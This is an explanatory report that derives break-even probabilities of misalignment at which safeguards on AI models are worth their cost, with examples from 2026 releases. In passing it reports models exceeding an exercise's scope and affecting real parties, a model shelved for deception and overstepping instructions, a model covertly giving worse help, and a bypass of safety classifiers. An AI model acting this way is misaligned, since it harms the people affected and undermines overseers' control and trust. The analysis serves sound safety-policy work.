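# Break-even misalignment probabilities for imposing safeguards on AI models

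## The decision and the quantities in it

A developer can monitor an AI model, cut its access to the internet, offer it only to selected customers, delay its release for a year, or decide not to build it. Each of these safeguards uses money or time, or forgoes good that the model would otherwise have done, whether or not the model is dangerous. The safeguard is beneficial only if the model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals or dispositions that could lead it to cause serious harm its developers do not want. No existing test can show for certain whether a model is misaligned, so a developer preparing a release, or a regulator deciding whether to permit one, has to decide based on the probability that it is.

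The break-even probability is the probability of misalignment at which restricting the model and leaving it alone have the same expected value. Someone should impose the safeguard only if they think misalignment is more likely than that. The break-even probability depends on the cost of the safeguard, the size of the possible catastrophe, the chance that a misaligned model would cause it, and how much the safeguard lowers that chance.

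### Four outcomes

Two choices and two possible states of the model (misaligned, or "sound" for short) make four outcomes.

| | The model is sound | The model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Developer and users get the full benefit of the model. Nobody loses. | Developer and users get the benefit for as long as nothing goes wrong. Everyone, including people who never used the model, runs the full risk of a catastrophe. |
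| Safeguard | Developer and users bear the cost. Nobody is any safer for it. | Developer and users bear the same cost. Everyone runs a smaller risk of a catastrophe. |

The cost appears in both cells of the bottom row, but the benefit appears in only one. OpenAI described such a cost in August 2026, when it wrote that tighter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays".

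*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) works through a medical version of this table. A risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. Each correct treatment scores +1, each needless one scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. With no other information, the person in charge treats nobody and scores 0. That person then gives an AI one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, the person treats the smaller group, and the average score is +0.4. A misaligned AI reports instead that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything already known, and checking the totals cannot expose it. The person treats the whole larger group, none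 of whom need it, and the average score is −0.6.

The safeguard here is withholding the extra fact. This fixes the score at 0 whichever kind of AI is involved, so it removes both the harm and the benefit. A milder safeguard only limits them. For example, if only a quarter of patients need treatment, a fact that singles out 1% of patients lets the AI cause needless treatment of at most 1%, and limits the possible gain in the same way. Real safeguards are mostly like this milder kind and leave some of the benefit and some of the risk.

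The table also shows that the cost of a safeguard falls mainly on the developer and its customers, while a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore usually require a higher probability of misalignment before imposing a safeguard than a regulator who counts everyone's losses.

### Which harms count

This report considers only harm from misalignment, but "safeguard" is also commonly used for protections against misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the word for monitors and refusal training that keep dangerous capabilities away from people with bad intentions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses intent to distinguish misuse, where a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm, such as helping a hacker attack a power grid, from misalignment, where the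 system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

Misuse and misalignment call for different measures, and developers addressed misuse first. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, noted that the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had until then come into force mainly because of human misuse. Reducing one risk can increase the other. A model that faithfully does what its user wants is more useful to a malicious user, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds that the size of this effect varies with the alignment technique and with who has access to the model. Some measures, such as monitoring, reduce both risks. A break-even probability for misalignment omits their benefit against misuse, so it understates their value.

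Honest mistakes are a harder case, and Anthropic's August 2026 account of misalignment risk excludes them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that recent incidents at OpenAI consisted mostly of incidental damage, done by models pursuing something else, and that a threat model built around intentional harm misses them. This is a reasonable objection. The definition used here counts a model as misaligned if its dispositions lead it to do serious damage on the way to some other goal, but not if it merely writes sloppy code. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a sound model has no chance of causing the catastrophe, so it understates the value of a safeguard that also catches honest mistakes.

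### The terms

Deciding whether to impose safeguards on an AI model is like adopting a dog whose history is unknown and deciding whether to muzzle it on walks.

| Term | Meaning | With the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability | A 1-in-100 chance of a $5,000 bill has an expected value of −$50 |
| Credence (*p*) | The decision-maker's probability that the model is misaligned | The owner puts the chance that the dog is a biter at 5% |
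| Misaligned | Having goals or dispositions that could lead the model to cause serious harm its developers do not want, whether or not it ever does | A biter, even one that never gets near a stranger |
| Safeguard | Any measure that limits what a model can do or how people use it, from monitoring and restricted access to delay or not building it | A muzzle, a short lead, or no walk |
| Safeguard cost (*C*) | Everything the decision-maker gives up by imposing the safeguard, apart from any risk it creates | The price of the muzzle, the lost games of fetch, the cancelled trip to the beach |
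| Alignment tax | The part of the cost that consists of extra expense or lost performance compared with an unsafeguarded model | The muzzle and the lost games of fetch, but not the cancelled trip |
| Catastrophe loss (*L*) | The value lost if the catastrophe happens, in the same units as the cost | $20,000 in surgery and legal fees after a serious bite |
| Conditional catastrophe probability (*q*) | The chance that a misaligned model causes the catastrophe when no safeguard is in place | An unmuzzled biter has a 50% chance of seriously biting someone during its life |
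| Effectiveness (*e*) | The fraction by which the safeguard reduces *q* | A muzzle that cuts that chance from 50% to 10% is 80% effective |
| Provocation (*d*, *k*) | Harm done by the safeguard when it makes a model more hostile: *d* is the chance that it turns a sound model hostile, *k* the proportional rise in harmful attempts by a misaligned one | The muzzle has a 1% chance of souring a gentle dog (*d*) and makes a biter lunge 20% more often (*k*) |
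| Break-even probability (*p\**) | The credence at which imposing the safeguard and not imposing it have equal expected value | The degree of suspicion at which muzzle and no muzzle are equally good |
| Audit | A test of the model for misalignment, made before deciding on the safeguard | An afternoon with a dog trainer before buying the muzzle |
| Value of a statistical life | The sum people pay to remove a small risk of death, divided by that risk; about $10 million in US policy | Paying $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death implies $10 million |
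| Background risk | The chance that the value protected by the safeguard disappears later for some other reason | The moths may get the coat that the muzzle saved |

### Misaligned is not the same as catastrophic

The credence *p* is about what the model is like, and the conditional probability *q* is about what a model of that kind would go on to do. People who argue about "the risk from AI" often treat these as one quantity, which would make the later calculations wrong.

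The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates misalignment from the harm it may cause. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", which may leave no visible trace. The report then splits each risk into three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm which nothing prevents. These correspond closely to *p*, *q* times *L*, and one minus *e*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains the argument, lists Anthropic's ratings for these factors. For kinds of misalignment already seen in its models, the company rates the probability of occurrence as high, since it has examples, and the expected harm as low. For severe misalignment that would show up across most uses and that nobody has yet noticed, it rates the probability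 as very low.

One known example came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. None of the runs caused a catastrophe. The episode is a reason to raise *p*, but it provides much less evidence about *q*.

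*q* depends mostly on a model's capabilities and circumstances. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls serious sabotage very unlikely as long as models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce. It calls serious sabotage "highly plausible" once models routinely run large technical projects with little oversight, though the exact likelihood then depends on the models' goals and how closely people watch them. A model can thus become more dangerous without any change in its dispositions if it becomes more skilled or its users stop checking its work.

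The period also matters, because *q* covers the whole time a model is in use and small chances add up. Suppose a misaligned model has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing the catastrophe each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. The chance is then about 9.5% over a million uses and about 63% over ten million. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives repeated exposure as one reason near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. Another is that a model able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many other systems.

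A broader definition of "misaligned" raises *p* and lowers *q*. If the term covers every model that has ever cheated on a task, *p* is close to 100% for current models and *q* is tiny. If it requires a stable hidden goal, *p* is much smaller and *q* much larger. Either definition works if it is used for both numbers, but taking *p* from the broad definition and *q* from the narrow one is a mistake that makes almost any safeguard look worthwhile.

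### The running example

All the calculations that follow use the same round numbers, which were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real case.

- The safeguard costs $0.5 billion (*C*).
- The catastrophe would destroy $1,000 billion of value (*L*).
- A misaligned model without the safeguard has a 10% chance of causing it (*q*).
- The safeguard halves that chance, to 5% (*e* = 0.5).

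We begin by leaving out provocation, audits and background risk. The unknown is *p*, and we want to find how large it must be for the half billion to be worth spending.

### Why look for a threshold

Working backwards like this is an established technique in regulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) described regulators who face a possible catastrophe, such as a financial meltdown or a terrorist attack, and cannot say how probable it is. Elsewhere Sunstein recommends that agencies struggling with their estimates ask how high a rule's benefits would have to be to justify it. US federal guidance also encourages this, as one aid to judgement among several.

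A break-even threshold is attractive for AI because published estimates of misalignment risk tend to be given in words. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk from Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had moved its rating from "very low" to "low". A rating of "low" can't be compared directly with a cost of half a billion dollars, but one can at least ask whether it means a probability above or below the threshold.

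It is often easier to agree on whether the probability of misalignment is above or below break-even than on the probability itself. In the medical example, suppose the only options are to give the AI the extra fact or to withhold it. Sharing gains 0.4 if the AI is aligned and loses 0.6 if it is misaligned, so the options break even when the chance of misalignment is 40%. A doctor who puts that chance at 2% and a colleague who puts it at 30% should both share the fact, so they can act without settling their fifteenfold disagreement. A third colleague who puts it at 50% should withhold the fact, so that colleague's disagreement with the other two is worth resolving.

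Always guarding against the worst case, without doing the break-even calculation, can be a mistake. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which covers hazards with unknown probabilities, says that this rule, though tempting, fails when the precaution is itself very costly or risky, when it rules out large benefits, or when it creates new and uncertain risks. A safeguard on an AI model can have any of these problems. Waiting for proof that a model is misaligned, however, can mean acting too late, because the proof may arrive together with the catastrophe.

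## Deriving the break-even probability

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is the credence *p* times the conditional catastrophe probability *q* times the loss *L*. The safeguard reduces *q* to *q*(1 − *e*) but adds a guaranteed loss *C*. The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which the expected losses with and without the safeguard are equal.

| Step | In symbols | Running example, in $ billions |
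|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | *pqL* | 100*p* |
| Expected loss with it | *C* + *pq*(1 − *e*)*L* | 0.5 + 50*p* |
| Set them equal | *pqL* = *C* + *pq*(1 − *e*)*L* | 100*p* = 0.5 + 50*p* |
| Subtract the remaining risk from both sides | *p* × *eqL* = *C* | 50*p* = 0.5 |
| Divide by *eqL* | *p\** = *C* / (*eqL*) | *p\** = 0.01, or 1% |

At a 2% credence in misalignment, doing nothing has an expected loss of $2 billion. The safeguard reduces the total to $1.5 billion, of which $0.5 billion is its own cost and $1 billion is remaining risk. At a 0.5% credence, doing nothing has an expected loss of $0.5 billion, and the safeguard raises the total to $0.75 billion.

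The table omits the model's benefits because the developer and its customers get them with or without the safeguard, except for the part that the safeguard gives up, which *C* already includes. If the safeguard is not building the model at all, *C* is the model's entire value and *e* is 1. For a model worth $20 billion, with the same *q* and *L* as before, the break-even probability is 20 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 20%.

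The quantity *eqL* is the expected loss that the safeguard averts if the model is certainly misaligned, which is $50 billion in the running example. When *eqL* is below *C*, the formula gives a number above 100%, so the safeguard is not worth its cost, however likely misalignment is. Suppose the model is so limited that it would have only a 0.04% chance of causing the catastrophe if misaligned. Then *eqL* is $0.2 billion, and spending $0.5 billion to halve the risk is not worthwhile even if the model is certain to be misaligned.

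The same equation gives the most a safeguard is worth at a known credence *p*, which is *p* times *eqL*. If the dog is a biter, the muzzle averts an expected $8,000 of damage (80% × 50% × $20,000). An owner with a 5% suspicion should therefore accept up to $400 in money and lost games of fetch.

### The same rule in medicine

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection.

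In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions behind the 1975 rule. There is one possible illness and one effective treatment for it. The treatment has the same downside, such as the risk of a complication, for healthy and ill patients, but only ill patients benefit from it.

Pauker and Kassirer then compared treating with not treating for each kind of patient. *B* is how much better off an ill patient is with the treatment than without it. *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with the treatment than without it. If the patient is ill with probability *p*, treatment gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*. The two balance when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, which gives:

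*p\** = *H* / (*B* + *H*)

In the AI case, a sound model corresponds to the healthy patient and a misaligned model to the ill one. A safeguard on a sound model only costs money, so *H* = *C*. A safeguard on a misaligned model averts *eqL* but still costs *C*, so *B* = *eqL* − *C*. *C* cancels in *B* + *H*, so the threshold is again *C* / (*eqL*). In the running example, *H* is $0.5 billion and *B* is $49.5 billion, so the break-even probability is 0.5 / 50 = 1%.

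It is easy to forget to subtract *C* from *B*, which amounts to assuming that the safeguard is free whenever the model is misaligned. This mistake hardly matters in the running example, where it gives a break-even of 0.99% instead of 1%. But for a safeguard that cost $25 billion and averted the same $50 billion, the correct break-even is 50% and the mistaken one is 33%.

The 1975 model accounted only for uncertainty about the diagnosis. In *Threshold analysis*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2018) added the risk that the treatment fails. In the AI version, effectiveness (*e*) accounts for the risk that the safeguard fails, and halving *e* doubles the break-even probability.

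Doctors treat some diseases at much lower probabilities than others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. By the same reasoning, a low probability of misalignment can justify cheap monitoring of a highly capable model, but cancelling a valuable model requires a much higher one.

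If *B* and *H* are equal, the break-even is 50%. Fudenberg and Liang get this result for groups of patients in which fewer than a third, or more than two thirds, need the treatment. For those groups, if misalignment is less likely than not, the doctor should let the AI use all the information that could help, and should withhold all of it if misalignment is more likely than not. In their example where 40% of patients need treatment, a misaligned AI has more opportunity to lie, so the break-even falls to 40%.

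The rule can also be written in odds, as Kaur (2026) does for the release of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of about 1%.

American negligence law has a similar test, named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this test, which Weil explains and then criticises in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a defendant is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. By that standard, a developer in the running example who skipped the safeguard at a credence above 1% would be negligent.

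This derivation assumes that no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) showed that when a test is available, two more thresholds mark the range of probabilities in which to test first.

### Counting the same doubt twice

The formula works only if *p* and *q* measure different things. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe how doctors break this rule when they define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent. The chance of that event is then counted twice, once as the probability of the disease and again as the harm that the disease does.

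Djulbegovic and colleagues use the example of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. In a trial, patients who had already had a clot and had finished 6 to 12 months of treatment received either rivaroxaban or a placebo. Another clot occurred in 42 of 594 patients (7.1%) on the placebo and 8 of 602 (1.3%) on the drug, an 81% reduction in risk. They weighed this benefit against a 4.8% added risk of major bleeding, initially counting a bleed as being as bad as a clot.

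The standard formula finds the break-even probability of disease by dividing the drug's harm by its effectiveness times the chance of another clot: 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83%. A doctor who mistook this for the break-even chance of another clot would give the drug to almost nobody. Every patient in the trial already had the disease, a tendency to form clots, so we can set its probability to 1 and solve for the chance of another clot instead. This gives 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. Patients on the placebo had a 7.1% chance, so the drug is worth taking.

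The 83% would instead make sense as the threshold for how sure the doctor must be that a patient has the tendency at all, if 7.1% of people with the tendency go on to have another clot. The 5.9% also depends on the patient's values, and falls to 0.3% for patients who think a clot is 22 times as bad as a bleed.

A similar confusion is possible with AI. "Misaligned", as used here, describes a tendency, like the tendency to form clots. But some people use the word only for a model that would cause the catastrophe if nobody stopped it, which makes *q* equal to 1. The break-even in the running example is then 0.5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.1%. This lower break-even doesn't make the safeguard more attractive, because the probability that a model is misaligned in the strict sense is also ten times lower.

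Suppose an adviser uses the strict definition, puts the probability at 0.3%, and forgets to change *q*. The adviser compares 0.3% with a break-even of 1% and recommends doing nothing. The expected loss is 0.3% of $1,000 billion, or $3 billion. The safeguard would have removed half of that for $0.5 billion, so the developer has turned down an expected net gain of $1 billion. The adviser counted the chance that a model with bad tendencies never does serious harm twice, first in the 0.3% and again by leaving *q* at 10%.

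The reverse mistake is to set *q* to 1 while using the broad definition. A developer who estimates a 0.5% chance of broad misalignment would compare this with a break-even probability of 0.1% and buy the safeguard, spending $0.5 billion to avert an expected loss of $0.25 billion.

One way to avoid both mistakes is to skip the diagnosis and ask only how likely the catastrophe is. *When should an effective treatment be used?* (Sinclair, Cook, Guyatt and colleagues, 2001) does this for medicine. It starts from the number of patients a doctor could treat before the combined harm of treating them equalled the harm of one prevented event. In the running example, a $1,000 billion catastrophe costs as much as 2,000 safeguards. Dividing 1 by 2,000, and then by the effectiveness of 0.5, again gives 0.1% as the lowest chance of catastrophe that justifies the safeguard.

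This version suits a forecaster who has a view about the catastrophe but not about the model's goals. Its disadvantage is that the forecaster must update a single number on evidence about both *p* and *q*, which is hard to do sensibly.

### Choosing how strong a safeguard to use

Most safeguards come in degrees. A developer can monitor a sample of a model's actions or all of them, and can also cut off its internet access. The figures below are invented, except for the cost and effectiveness of full monitoring, which are those of the safeguard in the running example. The credence is 2%, so the expected loss with no safeguard is $2 billion.

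| Safeguard | Cost ($ billions) | Effectiveness | Remaining expected loss ($ billions) | Total ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spot checks | 0.1 | 15% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Full monitoring | 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Full monitoring and no internet | 1.5 | 90% | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Cutting off the internet as well as monitoring everything is $0.3 billion better than doing nothing. It passes the basic test, since its break-even probability against no safeguard is 1.5 / 90, or 1.7%. But it is worse than full monitoring alone, because cutting off the internet costs another $1 billion and averts only another $0.8 billion of expected loss.

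Graded safeguards are therefore worth strengthening until the next dollar spent averts less than a dollar of expected loss. At a credence of 2%, each percentage point of effectiveness is worth $20 million (1% of $2 billion). Going from spot checks to full monitoring costs about $11 million per point, and cutting off the internet costs $25 million per point. In symbols, the best strength is where the marginal cost of effectiveness, d*C*/d*e*, equals *pqL*.

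The break-even probability for each step is its extra cost divided by the extra loss it would avert if the model were misaligned. Spot checks become worthwhile at a credence of 0.1 / 15, or 0.7%. Full monitoring should replace them at 0.4 / 35, or 1.1%, slightly above the 1% threshold that applies when the only alternative is doing nothing. Cutting off internet access is worth adding only above 1 / 40, or 2.5%.

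Choosing the safeguard with the best ratio of benefit to cost would also be a mistake. Spot checks avert $3 of expected loss per dollar, full monitoring averts $2, and full monitoring without the internet averts $1.20. Spot checks have the best ratio, but full monitoring leaves people $0.3 billion better off in total. For this reason, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, guidance for US agencies from the White House budget office (OMB), tells them to emphasise net benefits over ratios. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of a draft update to the government's main document on the subject, asks for total and incremental net benefits at different degrees of stringency, which the table and the step-by-step comparison provide. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that the Trump administration rescinded that update in January 2025, but the arithmetic here does not depend on it.

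Adding a middle option can change someone's decision even if their credence stays the same. In the example from Fudenberg and Liang where 40% of patients need treatment, a doctor who can only share or withhold the extra fact should share it if the chance of misalignment is below 40%. Suppose the doctor can also share a weaker fact that singles out just under a fifth of the patients. Sharing it gains about 0.2 if the AI is aligned and loses about 0.2 if it is misaligned. The doctor should now share the full fact below a 33% chance of misalignment, the weaker fact between 33% and 50%, and nothing above 50%. At 45%, the doctor should therefore share the weaker fact instead of withholding everything.

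Going one step at a time works when each extra bit of safety costs more than the last, but this is not always the case. If a model has ten ways out of a secure network, almost all of the benefit may come from blocking the last one. A developer who stopped at the first step whose cost exceeded its benefit would never get that far. In such cases the developer has to compare the totals for all the options, as in the table.

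### Assumptions

The formula is for a risk-neutral decision-maker, someone to whom a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion is as bad as losing $10 billion for certain. Most people are more cautious about large losses, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, objects that the Hand test ignores the cost of bearing a risk and so excuses people who skip some worthwhile precautions. Someone who would pay $2 to remove $1 of expected catastrophe loss has a break-even probability of 0.5% in the running example, instead of 1%.

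The formula also covers a single period, with one decision at the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead treats catastrophe as a monthly hazard, the probability that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. A monthly hazard of 0.01 gives a probability of about 11% over a year.

Suppose the 10% in the running example covers one year, and the model stays in use for three years at the same hazard. Then *q* rises to 27%. If a single payment of $0.5 billion still halves the risk, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%. If the developer has to pay $0.5 billion every year, the break-even probability is 1.1%. Whether the safeguard's cost recurs therefore matters a great deal for a model in long use. The hazard may also change from year to year. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* lists change over time, alongside repeated exposure, as a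 source of risk.

The formula also assumes only one model. A developer might instead have ten models from the same training process, so that either all of them are misaligned or none are. If all are misaligned, each has a separate 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe, and together they have a 65% chance. Putting the safeguard on just one of them does less good than in the single-model case, because one of the other nine may cause the catastrophe anyway. The break-even probability for safeguarding one model is 2.6%. For safeguarding all ten, at $0.5 billion each, it is 2%. But if the developer can build one monitoring system for $0.5 billion and use it on all ten, the break-even probability drops to 0.2%.

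Finally, the formula assumes that the safeguard does not make any models more hostile. If it does, the break-even probability is higher, and if the safeguard makes a misaligned model more dangerous overall, no probability of misalignment is high enough to justify it.

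## Estimating what a safeguard costs

The break-even probability is proportional to the safeguard cost *C*, so overestimating *C* by a factor of two doubles the break-even estimate. *C* is easier to measure than the other inputs, because developers can often compare the same model with and without the safeguard.

An estimate should start from what the developer would do without the safeguard. If a company already monitors its model to catch criminals, then looking for misalignment in the same records adds only the cost of the extra work. Money already spent, such as on training the model, doesn't count because the developer can't get it back either way. Each difference the safeguard does make needs a value in money, over the same period that *q* covers.

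| Cost | How to measure it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Computing that the monitors use, priced at what it could otherwise earn | The developer, or customers if prices rise |
| Staff time | Alerts × time per alert × wages, plus the value of any work that stops in the meantime | The developer |
| Harmless requests refused or sent to a weaker model | Value of those requests × the fraction of it lost | Users |
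| Lost capability | Gap in performance on the same tasks with and without the safeguard | Users, and the developer if sales fall |
| Delayed release | Weeks of delay × the weekly value of the improvement over models already on sale | The developer and users |
| Customers lost to rivals | Lost sales minus the cost of serving those customers | The developer, while rivals gain |

The alignment tax is everything in this table except the delay and the lost customers.

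Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and many concern safeguards against misuse, such as requests for help with hacking or biological weapons. They are still useful here because sending a harmless request to a weaker model is equally bad for the user whether the safeguard targets misuse or misalignment.

### Computing and staff time

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine what the model did. The monitoring covers training and testing in which capable models use tools, and all tool use by Astra, a model that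 OpenAI thought might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. The 20% applies only to the computing that is monitored, so if half of a developer's computing needed this monitoring, its total computing bill would rise by about 10%.

When computing is scarce, its market price can understate the cost of running monitors, because the developer has to take that computing away from customers or research. For example, when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it intended to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity.

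For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If one person from each team spends half an hour on a false alarm at $200 an hour, it costs $300. But if they can't clear it in time and the work pauses for six hours, idling computers that cost $2 million a day, the lost computer time costs $500,000. The safeguard's cost therefore depends far more on how many false alarms staff can't quickly resolve than on their wages.

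Safeguards also take skilled people away from other work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. The cost is whatever those people would otherwise have produced, which may be worth more than their salaries.

### Harmless requests and lost capability

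Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners, while Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable 5. At launch, they redirected most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, along with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5.

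Anthropic meant to stop some of those requests, and Opus 4.8 could still give a useful answer to many of the others, so this is not a 5% loss. But a false alarm can affect more than one request. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's explanation that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

Some users are also affected much more than the average. Anthropic tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high rates of rerouting, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. These may be some of the model's most valuable uses. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein designers. If biology were 1% of a model's use but 20% of its value, blocking it could remove up to 20% of that value. Estimates of *C* should therefore weight requests by their value to users.

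How much a safeguard interferes with harmless use can change quickly after launch. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Later in June, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that stops their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding more often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August a rewritten classifier reduced rerouting of biology requests by about 85%.

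Suppose the biology block cost users $10 million a month at launch, and the cost fell by 85% after two months. The total for the first year would be $35 million, compared with $120 million if nothing had changed. The actual monthly cost probably fell by less than 85%, because the requests that Fable 5 still wouldn't answer included professional work in virology and drug development.

Some costs are hard for users to notice. Silicon Canals reports that Fable 5, as launched, deliberately gave people developing advanced language models worse help without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Users who don't know about the restriction can't complain about it or switch models to avoid it, and they may rely on poor answers, so counting complaints would miss most of the cost. Anthropic also requires business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days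 to help it detect attacks. This requirement has no obvious price, but one could estimate it by asking customers how large a discount they would want in return.

Other safeguards affect every session. Cutting off a model's internet access or training it to ask permission more often makes it a little less useful for ordinary work, so developers should measure the loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks as well as dangerous ones.

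### Delay and restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that could use it to find weaknesses in important software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among them. Startup Intros (2026), a site that profiles companies, says that there were more than 40 such organisations and that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits.

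Everyone else waited nine weeks for a model of that class, until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Their loss was whatever Mythos Preview would have given them in that time beyond the best model they could already use. *C* should not include the $100 million in credits at face value, because the credits cost Anthropic only the computing behind them and benefited the organisations that used them.

OpenAI slowed down at an earlier stage. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

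In September OpenAI went further and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to exceed its instructions without checking back.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost much less than the model's whole value, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They lost only the improvement between the two models, and only until an acceptable replacement arrived. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says the improvement was expected to be major, especially for work without human help.

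This distinction has a large effect on the break-even. In the earlier example of never building a model worth $20 billion, the break-even was 20%. Suppose instead that shelving the model means waiting eight weeks for a replacement, and that the improvement is worth $50 million a week. *C* is then $0.4 billion, and with the same *q* and *L* the break-even is 0.4%. This assumes the replacement is aligned. If it is just as likely to be misaligned, the developer has only put off the same risk by eight weeks. If the model speeds up medical research, a delay can also lead to deaths, which some published mathematical models include.

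A developer can also keep a model for its own use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' most capable models are safe to release, and that some of the debate is about keeping future models internal. Customers would then get none of the improvement, while the developer would lose sales but keep the model's help with research. Some of the risk would remain, since a misaligned model could do harm from inside the company.

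### Customers who go to rivals

When a customer leaves for a rival, the developer's loss is mostly the rival's gain. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 a year and costs $250 to serve. The developer loses $750 of profit, and a rival with similar prices and costs gains $750. Society loses only the value the customer gives up if the rival's model suits them less well. A regulator adding up costs for everyone should count only that lost value, but the developer will count the full $750.

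Developers take this private cost seriously. In April 2025, OpenAI added a line to its safety framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later wrote that the company's pause had a competitive cost, and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

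Lost customers can also change the risk, because the rival's model may be more or less dangerous than the developer's. Suppose that in the running example 30% of use moves to a rival's model that has no safeguard, a 2% chance of being misaligned and the same *q*. If risk is proportional to use, this move adds an expected loss of $0.6 billion and removes 30% of the risk that remains in the developer's model. If *C* stays at $0.5 billion, the break-even rises from 1% to 1.7%. If the rival's model instead had a 0.5% chance of being misaligned, the break-even would stay at 1%, because a developer's model with a 1% chance of being misaligned and a safeguard would be exactly as dangerous as the rival's model without one.

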